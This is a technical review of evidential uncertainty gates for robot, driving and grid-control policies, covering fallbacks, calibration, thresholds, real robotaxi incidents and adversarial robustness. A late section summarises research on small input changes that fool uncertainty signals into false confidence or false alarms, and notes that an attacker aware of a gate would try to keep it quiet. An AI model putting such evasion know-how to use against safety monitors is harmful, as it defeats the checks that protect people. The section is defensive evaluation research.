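The study does not establish whether the uncertainty has to be evidential, because it tested an ensemble of five critics only on recorded episodes. Those tests measured how well each critic could tell unsafe episodes from safe ones. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the USB slot, balanced accuracy was 74% for the evidential critic, 64% for the ensemble and 58% for the ordinary critic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on unsafe episodes and the accuracy on safe ones, so 50% is chance. The evidential critic still missed 43% of the unsafe episodes.

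Its other advantage is speed, at 2.6 milliseconds per decision against 8.2 for the ensemble. The arm makes ten decisions per second, so either would fit easily into the 100 milliseconds available for each, and an ensemble gate is the obvious comparison to run.

The changed scenes appeared only in these separate tests, so the reductions in unsafe events during learning come from ordinary scenes, where the robot's own exploration was the main source of unfamiliar situations. To confirm that the changed USB scenes were different, Shithil and Liu measured the Mahalanobis distance of the critic's features from those of ordinary scenes. It averaged about 1.2 in ordinary scenes and exceeded 8.5 in the changed ones. A threshold on this distance would probably have detected the change without any evidential output.

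### Doubt along imagined futures

The Lucid World Model uses evidence to judge predictions. When an agent plans with a world model, it feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. A prediction eight steps ahead can be wrong because of an error at step three, even if the situation at step eight looks familiar.

Wen and colleagues therefore give each imagined step a trust of about 1 − u, where u is the vacuity of the model's prediction, and multiply these values from step to step. Suppose vacuity is 0.4 at steps three and four and at its minimum of 0.01 elsewhere. The cumulative trust is then 1 for the first two steps, 0.61 after the third, and 0.37 from the fourth onwards. The agent gives less weight to imagined rewards that come after a step with high vacuity.

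Wen and colleagues let the model imagine 15 steps ahead and discarded the fifth of the steps with the lowest trust, the multiplied score. For a simulated running cheetah, this removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they used the vacuity of single steps. But predictions generally get worse with distance, and on three simulated tasks, discarding the most distant steps worked about as well as using trust. A fairer test compares only steps at the same distance. In that test, over ten runs, discarding steps by trust removed 11.0% of the error, compared with 6.8% for single-step vacuity and 3.6% for entropy. The product does contain information beyond the number of steps, but much of the 32% comes from distance alone.

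They also compared the signal with seventeen others on four existing world models, using eleven of the others in each of two tests. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze and checked whether each signal was higher in the new room than in the familiar parts. The table shows AUROC, for which 50 is chance.

| World model | Trained vacuity | Same formula, ordinary training | Evidential head added later | Entropy | Best of the eleven |
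|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 77 | 24 | 48 | 31 | 48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 83 | 37 | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| EMERALD | 96 | 72 | 85 | 40 | 85 |
| OC-STORM | 82 | 75 | 57 | 75 | 75 |

The trained vacuity was best on all four. The same formula applied to an ordinarily trained model did much worse on three of them, so the training matters more than the form of the output. An evidential head fitted to a finished model's features did not reliably help.

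Many of the other scores are far below chance. Image reconstruction error, for example, scored between 5 and 9 on the three models that could provide it, which means the new room was almost always easier to reconstruct than the familiar maze. This may be because the room's walls had familiar textures and its layout was simple. A different room might produce a different ranking.

The other test replaced the agent's imagined actions with random ones and measured how much each score rose. Trained vacuity rose the most in all sixteen combinations of model and task. It rose more than fivefold for a simulated walker with OC-STORM, but only 15% for the survival game Crafter with R2-Dreamer, where another score rose 14%. These ratios are hard to compare across scores because scores also differ in how much they normally vary. A 3% rise can separate the two cases perfectly if the score barely varies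 otherwise, while a score that varies widely can double and still overlap a lot.

Wen and colleagues then set an alarm threshold for each score from its values in familiar situations. Over twenty consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, the vacuity alarm sounded before every fall, a median of four steps ahead. The alarm based on the entropy of the same predictions never sounded. This result covers only falls, so it does not show how often the vacuity alarm sounded when no fall followed. The alarms did not change the cheetah's actions, and whether four steps are enough to prevent a fall depends on the fallback.

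In the maze with the opened door, the alarm sounded on 25 of 29 walks into the new room, but never with the ordinary model. On ten more walks, it sounded on eight, while two kinds of ensemble raised no alarm.

In a different part of the maze, Wen and colleagues repainted the far half of a dead end after training and left the walls where they were. They ran the agent twice with the same weights and random seed, once ignoring vacuity and once with a veto rule that made it turn round whenever vacuity stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. The veto fired at step 24, and the agent reached its goal at step 190. Without the veto, the agent circled in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362.

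The comparison is clean because the runs differed only in their use of the signal. But it is a single pair of runs, and turning back was bound to help because the repainted area was a dead end and the goal was elsewhere. If the goal had been behind the new paint, the same veto would have kept the agent away from it. The paint was harmless, so the veto responded to novelty and happened to correct an unrelated mistake.

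Across the two altered maps, 143 of 145 vetoes fired inside a changed room, so the rule rarely interfered elsewhere. All 127 vetoes on the map with the opened door were in the new room, and 16 of 18 on the other map were in the repainted one. These counts don't show how often the agent entered a changed room without a veto, or how often turning back was useful. The 127 vetoes in a single room may also mean that the policy steered back in when it regained control.

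A broader test used Crafter, where an agent has to find food and avoid dangers such as lava. At each step the agent simulated eight futures, scored them either with or without trust, and took the first action of the best one. Including trust changed the choice at 43% of steps. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps (about 204 to 190 in total). The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.041). It is probably a better guide to the typical benefit than the maze run, in which the veto nearly halved the number of steps.

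### Three kinds of evidence, three comparisons

The three studies gate on evidence about different questions, and their comparisons isolate different things.

| Study | What the evidence is about | Response | Main comparison | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | which move the expert would make | halt | softmax policy | the output and the presence of a halting rule |
| Shithil and Liu | how risky an action is | recovery policy | same critic, gated on risk only | the uncertainty trigger |
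| Wen and colleagues | what will happen next | turn back or choose another future | same agent, ignoring the signal | the use of the signal |

On a wet floor that looks dry, a robot's policy may have ample evidence for what the expert would do, while its world model, after receiving data that show wheel slip, has little evidence for what will happen next. Success with a safety critic or a world model therefore supports a gate on the policy's own Dirichlet output only indirectly. The direct support comes from Huang's maze, which has the weakest comparison of the three.

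The studies by Shithil, Liu, and Wen and colleagues show that acting on an evidential signal can be better than ignoring it. None of the three ran the same agent with the same fallback on a signal that takes less computation, such as entropy or a feature distance, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms. Wen and colleagues come closest. They note that in the run without a veto, entropy crossed its own alarm threshold for only one frame, so the three-frame rule would never have been triggered. This comparison covers only one run and one alternative signal, and their navigation agent was never in physical danger.

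The experiments also never tested a physical robot on a new kind of hazard with the gate switched on, or on something new but harmless that it had to get past to finish its task. Huang's obstacle was new and dangerous, but the policy met it only in synthetic frames. The paint in the maze was new but harmless. The real robot arm faced real hazards, but its gate was active only in scenes like those it had trained in.

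## When is stopping the safe action?

Stopping is safe if the machine has time to reach, from its current position, a state that stays safe without further decisions. Huang's maze agent can do this at every step because the obstacle doesn't move and the agent can stop instantly, but other machines often can't.

A moving car can't stop in time when an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance. Once it has stopped, its safety depends on where it is. It can stay on a hard shoulder for hours, but in the middle lane of a motorway every approaching driver has to avoid it.

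A drone can stop moving within seconds, but hovering needs constant control and drains the battery, so the drone must eventually land to stay safe. If it has four minutes of battery left and the nearest landing site is three minutes away, it can hover for at most one minute while it waits for help.

For a robot arm pressing on a part, "stop" is ambiguous. Suppose the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and the arm's target position is 2 millimetres inside the surface. An arm that holds this target keeps pushing with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram object, even while stationary. Backing off removes the force, but is wrong if the arm is also holding the part up. The designer has to decide for each phase of the task whether stopping means holding position, releasing pressure or keeping a grip.

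### How delay uses up the margin

A vehicle with speed v that starts braking after a delay t can stop within distance d if

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where a is its deceleration. Take a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s², with an unfamiliar object 60 metres ahead. Braking takes 33 metres, which leaves 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for noticing the object and deciding to stop.

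| Delay before braking | Distance covered in that time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 m | stops 23 m short |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | stops 7 m short |
| 1.4 s | 28 m | hits the object at 4 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | hits the object at 13 m/s |

The delays of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds are the average waits for one alarm and for three in a row in the earlier weak-signal example. Requiring three in a row would therefore cause a collision here, whereas stopping after one alarm would be comfortable.

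On a wet road that halves the deceleration, braking takes 67 metres, so even an immediate signal would come too late. At 10 metres per second on a dry road, braking takes 8 metres, and the time to spare grows from 1.3 to 5.2 seconds. A car could therefore slow down when its evidence starts to fall and stop only if it falls further. An unnecessary slowdown usually does less harm than an unnecessary stop, so the threshold for slowing down can be more sensitive.

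### Fallbacks and what they assume

| Fallback | What it does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | brakes or freezes | there is room to stop, and the place is safe |
| Retreat | moves towards familiar states | a way back exists, and familiar states are safe |
| Simpler verified controller | takes over while it can still recover | the assumptions behind its proof hold |
| Learned recovery policy | applies behaviour learned from near-failures | the situation resembles those near-failures |
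| Handover | lets a person decide | the person is available, informed and fast enough |

Di Palo and Johns designed their robot to retreat gradually. At each step, it searches for a series of actions that should lead to a more familiar state and adds 0.2 times the first of these to the policy's own action. It stops only if uncertainty still exceeds a threshold. The search uses the same learned model as the stopping rule, and that model was trained on the same data as the policy, so the actions it finds may be as unreliable as the policy's own.

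A learned recovery policy can also be unreliable in situations its training data doesn't cover. SEVI's was trained on demonstrations of near-failures, which cover situations that ordinary demonstrations avoid, but a new kind of hazard can be outside both sets. The fallback therefore needs its own test for unfamiliar situations, or a design that doesn't depend on training data.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, takes the second approach. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can verify. A monitor tracks whether the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and switches to it before the system reaches a state where it can't. In the braking example, the simple controller could be full braking. With ten decisions per second, the last safe point to switch is about 35 metres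 from the object, which is the braking distance plus the 2 metres travelled between decisions.

This switch works well with a gate on familiarity. If the monitor keeps the car in states from which it can stop, a stop triggered by low evidence can succeed at any time. But the proof covers only what the monitor measures. If the sensors miss the object or the road is more slippery than the proof assumes, the switch comes too late. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) proves related results for switching between any base policy and a fallback policy. Its proof bounds what can happen during each unbroken stretch of fallback control, so the guarantee depends on how good the fallback policy is.

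Handing over control brings in knowledge that the machine lacks, provided it hands over at the right time. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent skilfully jumped past it and ran to the end wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. One of the two best methods was to hand over when the policy's highest output probability was low. The other was to give the agent a random chance of handing over at every step, which works because an agent that is getting nowhere plays for longer and so is more likely to hand over. Using an ensemble to decide when to hand over did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for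 the usual detectors.

### The minimal risk condition

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an automated car's fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, defined as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. A remote operator may then request that the car move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but may not drive it.

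In January 2020, the vocabulary published by BSI, the British standards body, defined a *minimal risk condition* as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, without requiring a stop. By June 2020, the definition required a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk. The newer definition is easier to check but sets a lower standard for safety, since a stop can reduce the risk without being the safest option.

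In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation's drafting documents use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in its own lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

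These places differ greatly in risk. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, points out that the regulation neither requires a report when a car reaches the condition in an "unsafe location" nor defines that term. A manufacturer could therefore have a perfect record of reaching the condition even if its cars repeatedly stopped in dangerous places.

### When robotaxis stopped, and when one moved again

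On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

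A Waymo representative later told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, according to Stanford CIS, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first.

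Each request may have been sensible for the car that made it, but all the cars shared one fallback and needed it at the same time. Suppose 20 remote workers each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive per minute, a car hardly waits. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes.

A gate based on unfamiliarity is especially prone to such surges. The same inputs are unfamiliar to every car with the same policy, so an event that affects a whole city can trigger all their gates at once. Testing one car at a time would never reveal this. Waymo's account does not explain how its cars decide when to send requests, so the outage is evidence about fallbacks but not about Dirichlet outputs.

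Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo has since changed the software too, so that the company can tell the fleet about a regional outage and cars need not ask for help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This prevents the backlog but removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. Whether that is safer depends on how often the remote workers used to correct the cars.

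In the other incident, a car started moving again when it should have stayed stopped. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). According to Cruise's recall notice the following month, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not when someone is under the car. The error was a wrong belief about the situation, so a gate on uncertainty would have helped only if the software had been uncertain about what the car had hit.

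### Asking before an irreversible mistake

With the help of a mentor, Plaut and colleagues' agent comes close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, as described earlier. At each step it decides whether to ask as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
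3. If even that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random now and then, to correct the learning algorithm.

The second step makes familiarity depend on the action. If a state resembles a hundred others where the mentor turned left, turning left is familiar but turning right is not. A gate on the total evidence would treat both actions alike. The closest counterpart to this familiarity in a Dirichlet output is the evidence for the chosen action alone.

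Local generalisation formalises the assumption that knowledge transfers between similar states. Under this assumption, applying the mentor's action from a state at distance r adds at most L × r to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant L. A mistake in a familiar state therefore adds at most L × ε, and the learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes. Making ε smaller for longer tasks moves the total added risk towards zero.

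In a two-dimensional state space, the paper's settings give ε = 0.01 for a task of a million steps, and the agent asks random questions on 10% of steps. For a trillion steps, ε is 0.0001 and the agent asks at random on 1% of steps, but the number of random questions rises from 100,000 to 10 billion. Within one task, the agent should ask fewer questions about unfamiliar states as the mentor's answers cover more of the space, while random questions continue at the same rate. "Self-sufficient" here means that the questions someone still has to answer become a small share of all steps.

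Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result shows that asking the mentor too rarely can be unsafe even when each wrong action carries little risk. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, each with its own safe action, so an agent can't use the answer from one section to infer the safe action in another. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries at most a 0.005% risk of catastrophe. But an agent that has asked in only a tenth of the sections has to guess in the rest, and over a million steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

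Even where the guarantee holds, it has practical gaps. It compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor is unsafe, the agent will be too. It requires the agent to measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. It also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres during a five-second wait, and in San Francisco the waits were far longer. Plaut accepts that people respond slowly and that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, and recommends that agents act cautiously until help arrives, which means the halt itself still has to be safe.

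*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different trigger. Its agent yields to a mentor when it expects sufficiently bad future rewards. If all the rewards so far have been non-negative, the agent should gradually become confident that disaster isn't coming. This confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function for predictions about the distant future, but it typically comes much sooner for the near future. How long the agent needs its mentor therefore depends partly on how far ahead it looks.

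*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor. The agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, and it explores only states that are fairly close to familiar ones. The method assumes that potential rewards change gradually as states become less familiar, and that the agent can always abstain safely. A car in a fast lane or a drone with a low battery cannot always do so.

### The cost of stopping too often

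Stopping sometimes improves safety with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut describes a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The test did not compare these instructions with a general safety instruction that did not mention quitting, so part of the gain may come from the reminder to be careful. Quitting partway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent has deleted the old records and not yet written the new ones, finishing may be safer than stopping.

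The harm a stopped vehicle does depends on how many others have stopped nearby. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but several at the same junction can trap an ambulance. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns every stop the same loss, h. If h rises with the number of stopped cars, the best threshold for one car depends on how many others in the fleet have stopped, so somebody has to set it centrally.

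Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. If 199 of every 200 stops are false alarms, an operator who presses "resume" without looking is right 199 times. Waiting for that operator then adds delay without protecting anyone when the hazard is real. Lowering the threshold to catch more hazards can make this worse, because the extra stops are mostly false alarms.

Developers may also limit a system's ability to stop. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had failed to identify a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent violent braking on false alarms. It had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so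 the delay left only 0.2 seconds for braking.

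## How should the signal be calibrated and tested?

Uber added its one-second delay in response to false alarms. Before deployment, a designer can estimate how often a gate will halt a robot needlessly and how often it will miss a hazard. Many papers on evidential networks report calibration error, which doesn't measure either rate.

### Calibrated on average

To compute the expected calibration error, a tester sorts N predictions into bins by the probability of the chosen action. The tester then compares each bin's average probability, its confidence, with the share of its actions that were right, its accuracy:

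ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m.

A policy can have zero calibration error and still be wrong on every unfamiliar input. Suppose it gives its chosen action a probability of 0.9 on all of 1,000 test inputs, and is right on 900 of the 990 familiar inputs but wrong on all ten unfamiliar ones. Every prediction is in the same bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so the calibration error is zero. Grefsrud and colleagues warn that familiar data dominates any measure that averages over a whole test set.

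A useless policy can also have no calibration error. If experts choose each of four moves equally often, a policy that always gives every move a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated. For the same reason, the evidential network that collapsed to chance accuracy in Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiments had a misleadingly small calibration error.

Where data is scarce, a designer may not want perfect calibration. If one expert has passed a junction with two exits and turned left, the observed frequency of 100% is the only estimate that is right on average whatever the true frequency. The flat Dirichlet prior instead gives left a probability of 2/3. That is too low on average where experts nearly always turn left, but it avoids certainty based on one observation. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore treat calibration on plentiful data and caution on scarce data as separate questions.

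Another problem is that vacuity isn't the probability of any event, so a vacuity of 0.4 doesn't mean that something should happen 40% of the time. With four actions, it means the policy has six units of evidence, as in the Dirichlet output (7, 1, 1, 1). If this Dirichlet is right for the many situations that receive it, the true probability of the first action varies across those situations with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14. One demonstration per situation is enough to confirm the mean but not the standard deviation.

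Two demonstrations per situation provide a little more information. Two independent experts would both choose the first action in 0.7² + 0.14², or about 51%, of these situations. For (70, 10, 10, 10), which has ten times the strength, the figure is 49%. That gap would reach two standard errors only with about 3,500 pairs of demonstrations, and unfamiliar situations have no demonstrations. It is more practical to treat vacuity as a score that should be higher where the policy should stop, and to test directly whether it is.

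### Measures that bear on halting

| Measure | What it describes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | how well the score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones | results at the threshold in use |
| Risk–coverage curve | the error rate on accepted inputs, for each share accepted | rare inputs, and how bad each error is |
| Missed-hazard and false-halt rates | the gate's decisions at the deployed threshold | how late the stops come |
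| Detection delay | the time from the first sign of a hazard to the stop | hazards that the gate never detects |
| Closed-loop harm | accidents, losses and unfinished tasks with the gate switched on | whether the signal or the fallback made the difference |

Two signals with the same AUROC of 95% can lead to very different gates. The first scores 95% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar input and the other 5% below every familiar input. The second scores every unfamiliar input above 95% of the familiar ones and below the remaining 5%. If the designer allows false halts on 1% of familiar inputs, the first signal misses 5% of the unfamiliar inputs and the second misses all of them.

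Papers often reduce a risk–coverage curve to the area under it, which covers every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. If a robot has to act on at least 95% of steps to be useful, its error rate at 20% coverage is irrelevant. A single point, such as the highest coverage with an error rate below 5%, is easier to interpret.

The operator's experience depends on how common hazards are, as well as on the deployed gate's missed-hazard and false-halt rates. If one episode in 1,000 contains a hazard and the gate falsely halts 5% of ordinary episodes, there are about 50 false halts for every hazard.

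Average delay can also mislead. In the earlier braking example, the car had 1.3 seconds to spare. If its gate reacts after 0.2 seconds to nine objects in ten and after 2 seconds to the tenth, the average delay is 0.38 seconds, but the car hits one object in ten. The share of hazards for which the stop began in time is more informative, and it counts misses as failures.

### A threshold from ordinary episodes

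To limit false halts, a designer can run the policy with the gate off on ordinary episodes held out from training, record the highest vacuity in each episode, and set the threshold at a high quantile of these values. Using one value per episode avoids converting a false alarm rate per step into a false halt rate per episode.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the chance of a false halt is at most a permitted rate δ. For n ordinary episodes, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their highest vacuities, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 199 episodes and δ = 5%, k is 190. The highest vacuity in the next ordinary episode is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false halt is 5%. The method needs at least 19 episodes for a rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%.

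The 5% is an average over the sets of 199 episodes that the designer might have recorded. For one particular set, the true rate usually lies between about 2% and 8%. The 5% is also an average over conditions, which Haußmann and colleagues call marginal coverage. If a tenth of episodes take place at night, a gate that never halts by day but halts in half of the night episodes meets the 5% target. They note that a guarantee for each input is usually impossible without further assumptions.

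The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the recorded and future episodes is equally likely. A changed environment breaks this assumption. For example, vacuity might exceed the threshold in every episode after a warehouse replaces its lamps. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed hazards, because an episode with an unfamiliar hazard isn't exchangeable with the ordinary ones. To limit misses, the designer needs recordings of situations in which the policy does badly.

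### A power network that hands over control

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, sets a threshold from such situations. A learned policy controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated local electricity grid with 907 connection points. Its goal is to keep costs low without overloading lines or letting voltages leave their permitted range.

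The signal is disagreement between several networks that each predict a distribution of future returns, the total reward after penalties. It equals the average squared distance of these distributions from their average. If three networks predict distributions of the same shape centred on −16, −18 and −20, the signal is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. This isn't a Dirichlet strength, but the same procedure would work for vacuity:

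1. Compare the learned policy with a much better reference policy from the same held-out states, under disturbances such as demand surges, failures of solar panels and price spikes.
2. Label a state critical if the learned policy earns too much less reward than the reference, or breaks the grid's limits by too much more. In the main test, the limit was three times the gap that Zhang treats as acceptable.
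3. Compute the signal for all critical states and set the threshold at a low quantile. At the 10% quantile, a tenth of the critical states have a signal below the threshold, so the gate would miss them.
4. In operation, hand control to the fallback whenever the signal reaches the threshold.

The labels depend on harm instead of novelty, so an unusual but harmless pattern of demand doesn't count as critical. However, the designer needs a reference policy to define harm. A simulator can provide one, but for a robot in a kitchen the reference policy might have to be a human expert.

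The fallback controller solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the cheapest settings that respect the modelled limits. It considers only the current step, so it can't save battery power for the evening. Zhang tested the gate on separate episodes:

| Permitted share of misses in calibration | Episodes handed to the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed | Most a random gate would remove |
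|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Constraint cost is the penalty for breaking the grid's limits, and the excess is how much higher that cost is than the reference policy's in critical states. The last column is an addition to Zhang's results. It is calculated for a gate that hands over the same share of episodes at random to a fallback that removes the whole excess each time.

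The signal clearly does better than chance. At the stricter setting, 6% of the excess cost remains, compared with at least 24% on average for a random gate. But the learned policy keeps control in only a quarter of the episodes, so much of the 94% reduction comes from using the fallback most of the time. The 75.8% fallback rate also doesn't measure how often the fallback would take over on an ordinary day, which would determine whether the learned policy is worth having.

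Zhang's other tests show why AUROC is not enough to choose a signal. The ensemble and four scores based on the policy's features separated changed episodes from ordinary ones about equally well. The ensemble's AUROC was 97.1% to 98.6%, depending on its size, and the feature scores' was 96.7% to 97.7%. But the ensemble was much better at ranking changed episodes by harm. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the feature scores. With excess constraint cost, its correlation was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the feature scores.

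This is probably because the ensemble's networks predict returns, so their predictions differ most where a lot of reward is at stake. A feature distance measures novelty regardless of the reward at stake. A policy's vacuity measures the lack of evidence about which action an expert would choose, so it may behave more like a feature distance, and a designer should check its correlation with harm before relying on it.

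Zhang calibrated the threshold separately for each trained ensemble because the raw signals, like the totals of different evidential networks, had different scales.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a gate halts the robot in all of 300 unfamiliar situations. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 situations without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

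In Wen and colleagues' test, the alarm sounded before all twenty of the simulated cheetah's falls, but by the same calculation it could still miss up to 14% of such falls. Even with a bound of 1%, a large fleet of robots that meets 10,000 such hazards a year could miss up to 100 of them.

The calculation assumes that the situations are independent. Three hundred frames of the same box are close to a single test. If the 300 trials use ten objects 30 times each, and the gate either always or never detects a given object, only ten trials count and the bound is 26%. The designer also has to fix the threshold before the test, because lowering it until all 300 situations trigger a halt would guarantee a perfect score.

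The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test situations. Testing a robot with three hundred cardboard boxes of different sizes provides little evidence about how it will handle glass doors. No number of tests can cover everything a robot might meet, so anyone who reports a miss rate should also describe how the test situations were chosen.

### Inputs designed to mislead

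These statistics apply only when nobody chooses inputs to defeat the gate. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tests four kinds of Dirichlet network, including standard evidential networks and Posterior Networks, on inputs deliberately altered in small ways that would mean nothing to a person.

Such changes gave unfamiliar images enough evidence to pass as familiar, which is false confidence, and removed enough evidence from familiar images to make them seem unfamiliar, which is a false alarm. Before the changes, a standard evidential network scored 80.3 out of 100 (area under the precision–recall curve) at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Changes of one moderate size lowered the score to 34.6 when applied to the unfamiliar images and to 21.7 when applied to the familiar ones. Changes intended only to cause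 a wrong classification often left the evidence as high as before, so the evidence did not reveal them.

A robot with a falsely confident policy could act despite a hazard in front of it. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could halt the robot at will, which can be just as dangerous on a motorway.

Kopetzki and colleagues then trained the networks on altered inputs to make them more robust. They measured the percentage of images that a network correctly identified as familiar or unfamiliar and that also had a statistical guarantee that no small change to the image could reverse the result. The table gives the results for evidential networks at one noise level.

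| Altered inputs in training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 48.1 |
| Changed to cause wrong classifications | 84.2 | 8.4 |
| Changed to distort the uncertainty | 22.6 | 91.8 |
| Random noise | 56.6 | 74.4 |

The network in the second row now fails on almost all unfamiliar images, but a tester who looked only at familiar ones would consider it a great success. Random noise gave the best balance, but Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting where the network did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images. In the published version (2021), they report that training on altered inputs had only a minor effect. Median smoothing, which takes the median result from many noisy copies of an input, made the networks significantly more robust.

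*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025) finds that smoothed evidential networks are still significantly overconfident on manipulated inputs. Its method runs a trained network on several versions of an input that have the same meaning, and lowers the evidence if the outputs conflict. The conference version, *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, reports better detection of both unfamiliar and manipulated inputs, with high accuracy on familiar ones and no retraining. Running the extra versions loses some of the speed advantage of a single pass.

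In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) re-examined training on manipulated images and found that greater accuracy under attack does not reliably improve decisions about when to abstain. Three strong earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of manipulated CIFAR-10 images while keeping their error rate at 5%.

Sournac and colleagues' own method trains an evidential network to give similar Dirichlet parameters for an image and its manipulated version. Averaged over ordinary and manipulated images, its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in their summary. The share of all images that the network accepted but got wrong, averaged over thresholds, fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy removed most of the gain, so the evidential loss seems to help here.

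The network still misclassified more than four in ten manipulated images. It also abstains based on the entropy of the mean probabilities, so the results do not show that the Dirichlet strength is a robust signal. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* adds that this type of training is sensitive to the weight of the penalty on wrong evidence and can fail if that weight is unsuitable.

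Tests should include attempts to manipulate the signal as well as the action. In Zhang's simulated grid, disagreement generally rose as falsified sensor readings became more damaging, but the falsification targeted the predicted returns and costs. An attacker who knew about the gate would also try to keep the disagreement low. The fallback would also be at risk if it planned from the same false readings.

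### A minimal test protocol

A designer who wants to know whether a Dirichlet output makes a particular robot safer could proceed as follows.

1. Give every signal the same chance to halt the robot. Besides vacuity, include entropy, energy, a feature distance and, if possible, an ensemble. Set each threshold so that the gate halts the same share of ordinary episodes, and use the same fallback throughout. Add a gate that halts at random at the same rate. In Huang's maze, only the evidential policies had a halting rule.

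2. Keep the score the same in every test. Hofman and colleagues follow common practice in using total uncertainty to find mistakes and epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar images. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a robot whose gate uses one score needs that score to do well at both.

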